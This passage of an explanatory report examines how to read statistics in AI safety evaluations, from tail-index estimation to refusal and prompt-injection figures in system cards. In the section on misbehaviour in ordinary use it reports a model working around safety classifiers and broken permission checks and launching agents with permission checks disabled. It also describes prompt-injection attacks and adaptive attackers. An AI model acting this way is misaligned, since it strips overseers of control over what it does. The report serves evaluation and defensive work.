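Ranking the eleven models by tail average instead of by mean changes only the order of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Their confidence intervals overlap on both measures, so this swap may be due to chance. Both measures place gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek Chat seventh and eighth, in the same order, although the study uses this pair as its example of a decision that flips. Someone choosing among these models would have learned almost as much from the mean as from the tail average. Applying a limit on the worst 5% of prompts would still require the tail average.

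The size of a tail average also depends on the scale. *SHARP* combines four kinds of harm into a score H between 0 and 1 and converts it to approximately −log(1 − H). GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B have nearly equal tail averages before the conversion (0.984 and 0.998), but afterwards Llama's is almost twice as large (8.4 compared with 4.5). The judges' scores have no natural unit, so saying that one model has "twice the tail risk" of another means little without a reason to prefer one scale.

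### The shape of a tail

Two models with the same mean and the same tail average could still differ in how quickly their tails thin out. The usual way to measure this is to take the scores above a high threshold and fit a generalized Pareto distribution. Under this distribution, the share of those scores that exceed the threshold by more than y is

$$\left(1+\frac{\xi y}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi},$$

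where σ sets the scale and ξ is the tail index. The sign of ξ separates the three types from the previous section: positive for heavy, power-law tails, zero for exponential ones and negative for tails with a fixed limit. Small differences matter far out. The share of scores more than 10σ above the threshold is about 1 in 1,000 if ξ is 0.1, 1 in 22,000 if ξ is 0, and exactly zero if ξ is −0.1.

Estimates of ξ are also very noisy. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, tested whether the tail index adds anything to the mean and the tail average. Four open models, with 3 to 12 billion weights, each completed 30,000 sentence openings from a public toxicity benchmark. A classifier called Detoxify gave each completion a probability of being toxic. Before these runs, Zhou fixed five checks that any pair of models had to pass:

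1. The models have practically equal means. The whole 95% interval for the difference must lie within a set tolerance.
2. The tail averages of the worst tenth are practically equal in the same sense.
3. Each model has at least 500 scores above the threshold.
4. A goodness-of-fit test doesn't reject the generalized Pareto distribution for either model.
5. Each estimate of ξ changes by less than 0.05 when the threshold moves up or down by two percentiles.

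For the first two checks, Zhou requires positive evidence that the two means are close, because a test that finds no significant difference between them may have too little data. A pair that passes all five checks counts as different in shape only if the two 95% intervals for ξ don't overlap and the estimates differ by more than 0.10.

### How many scores a tail index needs

For large samples, the standard error of an estimate of ξ is (1 + ξ)/√n, where n counts only the scores above the threshold. The standard error of the difference between two models is √2 times as large. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference Δ with a 5% false-positive rate, Δ must be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors. Solving for n gives

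$$n\ge\frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,(1+\xi)^2}{\Delta^2}.$$

The table takes ξ to be near zero and the threshold to be the 95th percentile, so that one score in 20 counts.

| Difference in ξ | Scores above the threshold, per model | Prompts per model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 393 | 7,860 |
| 0.10 | 1,570 | 31,400 |
| 0.05 | 6,280 | 125,600 |

These are minimum figures. Zhou's rule is stricter than the test behind the formula. In simulations with about 1,500 scores above the threshold, it detected a true difference of 0.15 about 90% of the time. It detected a true difference of exactly 0.10 less than half the time, because about half of the estimates fall below the required 0.10. Heavier tails also require more data, and if ξ is 0.9, detecting a difference of 0.10 takes about 113,000 prompts per model.

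The forecasts in the previous section use too few scores to test their own assumptions well. Jones and colleagues fit a line to the ten highest scores. By the same formula, the standard error of ξ would then be roughly 0.3, too large to tell an exponential tail from a moderately heavy or bounded one.

### Three findings that disappeared

In a pilot, Zhou compared one model, Qwen2.5-3B, with and without random noise added to its input. With 2,000 prompts each, the estimates of ξ were 0.69 and 0.97, an apparent difference of 0.28, and the goodness-of-fit test did not reject the fits. With 30,000 prompts, the estimates were 0.907 and 0.916, a difference of 0.009.

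The pilot fails the third check because each run had only 100 scores above the threshold. By the formula, the standard error of the difference was about 0.26, so a difference of 0.28 could easily have arisen by chance. The intervals, 0.24 to 1.00 and 0.65 to 1.33, also overlapped widely.

The second false finding came from the scores' upper limit. In the main runs, ξ was between 0.91 and 1.21 for all four models, which would mean very heavy tails. But the scores are probabilities, which can't exceed 1, so their tails can't stay heavy up to that limit. Three of the four fits failed the goodness-of-fit check. For the largest model, Mistral-Nemo, the estimate of ξ fell from 1.21 at the 95th percentile to −1.01 at the 99th, where many scores were bunched just below 1.

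Zhou then converted each score s to its log-odds, log(s/(1 − s)), which has no upper limit. At the 99th percentile, all four fits passed, with ξ between −0.18 and 0. Zhou concludes that the true tails are light. This is correct for the log-odds, but much of the change comes from the conversion itself. The logarithm of a quantity with a power-law tail has an exponential tail, and for small scores the log-odds are nearly equal to log s, so an index near 0.9 for the raw scores and near 0 for the log-odds can describe the same data. The log-odds are easier to fit, but there is no reason to consider them a more accurate measure of harm.

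The third false finding came from trying several thresholds. Using the log-odds, Zhou compared all six pairs of models at five thresholds, from the 95th to the 99th percentile. At the 97th, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B passed the first four checks. Their estimates of ξ differed by 0.139 and their intervals didn't overlap, so a paper that reported only this threshold could have presented the difference as real. No pair passed all four checks at any other threshold. The result also fails the fifth check, because Qwen's estimate changed by more than 0.05 at neighbouring thresholds.

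### One comparable pair

The final comparison used the log-odds and the 99th percentile. Only one of the six pairs, again Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B, had practically equal means and tail averages. Their estimates of ξ differed by 0.095, just under the required 0.10, and their intervals overlapped. Zhou reports only that the one available pair showed no large enough difference, not that no such difference exists. Halving the tolerances leaves no comparable pairs, and doubling them gives three, none of which differ enough in ξ.

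Even that one comparison doesn't meet all the checks. Only about 300 of the 30,000 scores are above the 99th percentile, and the third check requires 500. By the formula, 300 scores are enough to detect a difference of about 0.23, but not 0.10. The fifth check can't be fully applied either, because there is no percentile two points above the 99th. Zhou had also planned to use the 95th percentile of the raw scores, and chose this threshold only after seeing the data. The change worked against a positive finding here, but Zhou acknowledges that similar choices could produce one elsewhere.

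The study therefore gives good reasons to distrust a tail index from a few thousand prompts, but it is weak evidence that models' tails have the same shape. It used one benchmark and four models, and no pair of real models has yet both passed all five checks and shown a difference. The simulations show that the final comparison rule can detect a true difference, but they don't test most of the checks.

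Zhou also scored the same completions by their improbability under Qwen2.5-3B, one of the four models in the comparison. This score has no upper limit, but the generalized Pareto distribution still failed to fit for any model, because the tail mixes several unrelated kinds of text. Examples include website code, a stray end marker and stilted instructions about font colours. Improbability was a poor measure of harm, and reading a few dozen of the highest-scoring outputs would have shown this before anyone fitted a curve.

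## Judging a published safety figure

Readers of a safety report can't rerun the tests, but they can often work out from the published numbers how much evidence supports them. AI companies publish most of these numbers in system cards, long documents that accompany new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which is the same model with looser safeguards, has enough detail to check several kinds of figure. Anthropic has since released version 5.2 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), but the same checks apply to any version.

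*How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, an analysis of documents from four developers, proposes that an outsider should be able to trace the path from a measured behaviour to a safety claim, then to the mitigations and the remaining risk.

### One failure in 300 prompts

Anthropic tested the model on 300 election-related requests that break its usage policy and reported a harmless-response rate of 99.67% (± 0.66%). That rate matches one failure in 300. One failure gives a standard error of 0.33 percentage points, so the ± 0.66% is about two standard errors, which is the usual margin for a 95% interval.

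The normal approximation works badly with so few failures. The exact interval for the failure rate is 0.01% to 1.84%, while the published one has an upper limit of 1.0%. Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on the same requests, with no ± shown, but zero failures in 300 is compatible with a failure rate of up to 1.2%. Both models clearly refuse nearly all plain requests of this kind, but the test can't show which refuses more.

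It is also a poor guide to how the model responds to persistent users. Anthropic ran longer conversations in which a simulated user pursued a harmful election-related goal, and the model behaved appropriately from start to finish in 90% of them (± 5%).

### Recovering a missing sample size

Anthropic's broadest test of harmful requests covers 16 policy areas in seven languages. The model facilitated the requested harm in 5.33% of responses without a system prompt, and in 0.47% with the system prompt from claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer product. The results table omits sample sizes, but readers can roughly estimate them from the ± values. If the outputs are independent, the sample size is n = m(1 − m)(1.96/±)², where m is the proportion of responses that facilitated harm.

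| | Failure rate | Published ± (points) | Outputs that would give this ± |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1, no system prompt | 5.33% | 0.73 | about 3,600 |
| Fable 5.1, claude.ai | 0.47% | 0.08 | about 28,000 |
| Fable 5, no system prompt | 3.06% | 0.21 | about 26,000 |
| Opus 5, no system prompt | 3.66% | 0.16 | about 53,000 |

Opus 5's count is about twice Fable 5's, which makes sense because Anthropic pools runs with and without extended reasoning for models that offer both. The first row is unusual, either because Anthropic used about an eighth as many outputs as it did for the claude.ai result or because it calculated the error differently. Anthropic could clarify which by adding one line to the table.

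Even with the wider interval, Fable 5.1's failure rate without a system prompt is more than four standard errors above Opus 5's. A company that plans to use either model without a system prompt can rely on the ranking for requests like these. But a company that writes its own system prompt can't use either of Fable 5.1's failure rates and will have to run its own test.

The 5.33% is harder to use as an estimate of harm, because Anthropic grades strictly to catch more kinds of failure. In one scenario, the model declined to name an injection dose but then described how to make an injection safer. Most of the gap with Opus 5 came from requests about illegal substances, where this pattern is common. A breakdown of the flagged responses by severity would therefore be more useful than a larger test.

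### Prompt injection over several attempts

In a prompt injection attack, someone hides an instruction in material that an agent will read, such as an email. The security firm Gray Swan built a benchmark of 1,804 such attacks in 37 scenarios, choosing attacks that had worked across several models. Anthropic reports the chance that an attacker succeeds within a given number of attempts:

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
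|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

This is good practice because readers can choose the column that fits their product. Anthropic also breaks down Fable 5.1's figure at 15 attempts. The figure is 4.1% when the agent operates a graphical interface, 0.3% for coding and 0.0% for other tool use, so a company that needs only a coding agent can ignore most of the risk in the overall figure.

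An earlier card's curve covered more attempts. VentureBeat reports that, without safeguards, attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 through a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time on one attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200. With safeguards, the 200-attempt rate was 57.1%. If every scenario had a 17.8% chance of breaking on each attempt, practically all of them would have broken within 200. The curve therefore shows that some scenarios were much harder to break than others, which a one-attempt rate alone could not show.

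The Fable 5.1 card also gives raw counts, because Anthropic wanted to check a side effect of its safeguards. When a classifier blocks a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Attacks succeeded in one of the 1,653 runs that the older model handled and in four of the 5,471 that Fable 5.1 handled. Anthropic concludes that the switch doesn't make the system less robust on this benchmark. But the exact 95% confidence intervals are 0.002% to 0.34% for the older model and 0.02% to 0.19% for Fable 5.1, so the older model could be several times easier to attack and still produce these counts.

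Together, the runs contain five successes in 7,124, or 0.07%, with an interval of 0.02% to 0.16%. The upper end is well below Opus 5's 0.4%, so the improvement is probably real. Its size is less certain, because the runs come from only 37 scenarios and the interval was calculated as if the runs were independent.

It is also unclear how Anthropic averages the attempts. For Fable 5, the older model handled 60% of runs, and attacks succeeded in 1.13% of those and 1.43% of the rest. The success rate across all runs was therefore about 1.25%, roughly twice the 0.6% in the table. Anthropic probably weights each scenario equally, or does something similar, instead of weighting each run equally. A reader who wants to predict the number of successful attacks needs to know which weighting Anthropic used.

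The benchmark also changes between cards. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives the attack success rate against Opus 5 at 15 attempts as 2.0%, from Anthropic's July card. By September, the rate for the same model was 4.8%, after the benchmark gained nine scenarios and 670 attacks and Anthropic began including the switch to the older model. Comparing Fable 5.1's 1.0% with the July figure would understate the improvement. The same article reports no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios. Even if those scenarios were a random sample, up to 2.3% of similar ones could be vulnerable.

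These figures can help a company choose a model, but they don't show what a well-prepared attacker could do. Anthropic gives the example of one email sent to a thousand inboxes. If each copy contained an attack picked at random from the benchmark, the 0.07% rate would give 0.7 successes on average. An attacker who had found one attack that works half the time would average 500. The figures don't show how θ varies between attacks, but the benchmark has about four runs per attack, which is enough for a rough estimate. Anthropic could publish how many attacks succeeded in none of their runs, in one, in two and so on. It already runs separate tests with attackers who adapt, and warns that fixed sets of known attacks can give a false sense of security.

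### Red-team requests are not a random sample

Some of the largest numbers in a system card have no useful confidence interval. Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company, spent about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests trying to get Fable 5.1 to reproduce known software exploits. It never obtained a working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. The testers chose each request in light of the earlier answers, so the requests were steps in a search over a limited set of tasks rather than independent trials. It would therefore be wrong to divide three by 6,500 and conclude that the success rate is below 0.05%. The number of tasks and the hours spent on each would better measure how hard the testers looked.

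The result also depends on what tools the attacker has. In four sessions, the testers got a working exploit by combining Fable 5.1's harmless-looking answers with work from a weaker model. Anthropic expects weaker models could have produced comparable results unaided. If so, Fable 5.1 added little risk. Running the weaker model alone on the same tasks would test this.

### Ten runs of 61 malicious requests

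Anthropic wrote 61 malicious requests, such as requests for malware, to test its coding agent, Claude Code, and ran each one ten times without additional safeguards. The model refused 90.3% of the time, which means 551 refusals and 59 failures in 610 runs.

The table has no interval, and the counts alone don't determine one. If θ is the same for every request, the 610 runs are independent and the 95% interval is ± 2.3 points. If the model always treats a given request the same way, there are only 61 independent observations, and the interval is ± 7.4 points.

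The same uncertainty affects the risk from retries. The 59 failures could come from six requests that the model nearly always carries out, or from 59 requests that it carries out once each in ten runs. The share of requests with at least one failure in ten tries could therefore be anywhere from 10% to 97%.

Anthropic has the data to settle this with eleven numbers: how many requests the model refused zero times, once, and so on up to ten times.

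These numbers would also help readers compare models. Opus 5 refused 83.6% of the time, a rate 6.7 points lower. For these 61 requests, the difference is at least 3.5 standard errors. For malicious coding requests in general, it could be as little as 1.1 standard errors, if each model either always or never refuses a given request and the two models' failures are unrelated.

### At least once or every time

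An agent's success over repeated runs can also mean two different things. Someone who can check the results and keep the best one needs at least one success in k runs (often called pass@k), while someone who relies on the agent every day needs all k runs to succeed (often written pass^k). If an agent completes a task 90% of the time, eight independent runs will almost certainly include a success, but all eight will succeed only 0.9⁸ ≈ 43% of the time.

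For a set of tasks with an average success rate of 90%, the answer depends on how the rate varies between tasks:

| Success rates | At least one success in 8 runs | All 8 runs succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 90% on every task | practically 100% | 43% |
| 100% on half the tasks, 80% on the other half | practically 100% | 58% |
| 100% on nine tasks in ten, 0% on the tenth | 90% | 90% |

For a given average success rate, variation between tasks raises the share of tasks on which every run succeeds and lowers the share with at least one success, as it did for attacks. Both effects follow from Jensen's inequality. An agent with a 90% average could therefore be reliable on most tasks or fail some of the time on all of them.

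The effect was large in the 2026 *cua-speedrun* results, where GPT-6 Astra's average success rate on 50 computer-use tasks was 87.2%. If every task had that rate, all five runs would succeed on about 50% of tasks. In fact, all five succeeded on 84%, and at least one succeeded on 88%. A user of this agent would gain little from retries and more from finding out which tasks it can't do.

Five runs are not many, though. An agent with a true success rate of 90% on a task has a 59% chance of completing it five times in a row, so with more runs the agent would probably fail occasionally on some of the tasks it completed every time. Real runs may also fail together, for example when a website the agent depends on changes its layout.

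Safety requires the model to refuse a malicious request on every run. If it refused each of the 61 malicious requests with 90.3% probability, it would refuse only 36% of them in all ten runs.

Anthropic also uses a median in its test of simulated political influence campaigns. To measure what the model is capable of, it ran the test with a version that had less safety training. In a scenario about discouraging voters, the median of eight runs at the highest difficulty was 29.5 out of 32, up from 24 for Mythos 5. A campaign organiser who can run the agent eight times and keep the best campaign would care about the highest score, while one who wants to leave it unattended would care about the lowest. Publishing all eight scores would show both, and the range between them would contain the true median with 99% confidence.

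But the extra scores would not settle the decision Anthropic has to make. Its threshold for harmful manipulation depends partly on whether real people would come to trust the model, but the test used only simulated targets. The scores are also close to the maximum. Anthropic therefore calls the result inconclusive, and only a different test could change that.

### Misbehaviour in ordinary use

While Anthropic's staff were using Fable 5.1 before its release, monitoring caught the model working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks. In very rare cases, it launched other agents with permission checks disabled. According to the card's summary, these incidents occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions.

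A completion is one response from the model, and an agent may produce hundreds of them for one task. If each completion independently had a 0.01% chance of such an incident, a task with 200 completions would have about a 2% chance of at least one. If the incidents clustered in a few difficult tasks, a much smaller share of tasks would be affected. A manager deciding whether to leave agents unattended needs to know how many tasks were monitored and how many of them had an incident.

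The figure also includes only the incidents that the monitoring caught. Anthropic could estimate what share the monitoring caught by inserting known examples of the behaviour, much as the MagicSchool team tested its judges.

In Anthropic's automated audit, Fable 5.1 showed slightly more misaligned behaviour overall than Opus 5 and less than Mythos 5. Auditors design the scenarios in such audits to provoke misbehaviour, so the result can help a company choose between models but can't predict how many incidents the company will have.

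An audit score also does not determine a company's overall assessment of risk. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 described Fable 5's alignment risk as "very low". In September, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low rather than very low, even though its new model did better in the audit than Mythos 5. It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests.

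Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a warning that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings. OpenAI tells readers to consider the remaining failures, the evidence that the model can recognise tests, and the limits of monitoring.

### Percentages without a base and scores without a threshold

Some published percentage changes can't support a decision until the reader finds the starting rate. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Claude Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests. That is 55,000 fewer blocks per million requests if the previous model blocked 10% of them, but only 550 fewer if it blocked 0.1%. The effect on safety also depends on whether the newly allowed requests are harmless. Anthropic says the safeguards are as strong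 as before, which readers could check if it published separate block rates for harmful and harmless requests.

In a safety overview, OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly safer than GPT-5.6 Sol in higher-risk scenarios, with fewer unnecessary refusals. This is a good reason for someone who already uses the older model to switch. It doesn't help someone decide whether the new model is safe enough to use at all, because they can't work out its failure rate without knowing the older model's. That reader needs the full system card.

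Google DeepMind publishes full evaluation results in safety reports and summarises them in model cards. It may update a card after release, according to its *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026). Anyone who cites a rate from a model card should record the date and look for the counts in the safety report.

A precise score isn't much use if nobody has specified what score would change the decision. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, makes this complaint about Anthropic's biology tests, in which teams of experts used the model to write research reports. No report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic decided that the model had not reached its next risk threshold. Mowshowitz agrees but asks what higher score would have reversed the decision. The highest score also tends to rise as more teams take part, so a threshold for it should specify the number of teams.

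### A short reporting template

Most of these gaps would take only a few lines to fill. The right-hand column applies a template to the Claude Code test.

| What to report | Claude Code refusals |
|---|---|
| The quantity estimated | Refusal rate for malicious coding requests, with the default system prompt and no additional safeguards |
| Counts | 551 refusals in 610 runs |
| Outputs per prompt | 10 for each of 61 prompts |
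| 95% interval for new prompts | ± 2.3 to ± 7.4 points, depending on the next row |
| Per-prompt rates | Missing: the number of prompts refused 0, 1, … 10 times |
| Judge error | Missing: how often the judge misses a failure or flags a proper refusal |
| Largest scale the data support | Ten tries per prompt, and a population in which no important kind of request is rarer than about 1 in 20 |

The last row is meant to keep readers from claiming too much from a good result. With ten runs per request, the evaluator can calculate the chance of a failure within ten tries, but needs a fitted curve to estimate it for 1,000. The limit of 1 in 20 comes from the number of prompts. If the 61 prompts were a random sample, a kind of request that makes up 5% of the population would have only a 4% chance of being missing from the test. A kind that makes up 0.1% would probably be missing, in which case the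 test would provide no evidence about it.

A developer that has already run the test can report the first five rows with little extra work. Measuring the judge's error requires people to label outputs. Labelling 400 outputs at two minutes each takes about 13 hours, which is reasonable for a major release. That sample is large enough when failures are common, as they are here. When failures are rarer than the judge's false alarms, the developer should have people read the flagged outputs instead. Generating repeated outputs takes more computing time, but ten runs on a random subset of the prompts would be enough to show roughly how θ varies.

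Publishing more detail could also help attackers, but the risk depends on the kind of detail. The text of a successful attack stays dangerous after the developer replaces the model. Gray Swan chose its 1,804 attacks because they worked across models, and Anthropic found that browser attacks developed against Claude Opus 4.7 still work on newer models when additional safeguards are off. Publishing test prompts can also spoil the test, because later models may train on them.

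Breakdowns by topic or type of agent carry less risk. They show attackers where to look, but an attacker could learn the same thing with a few dozen attempts, and customers need the information to decide where to use the model. If a weak area is both severe and easy to exploit, the developer can fix it before publishing the breakdown. The per-prompt counts don't include the prompts' wording, so an attacker would learn only that some unnamed requests succeed more often than others. Customers can use the counts to decide whether to limit retries.
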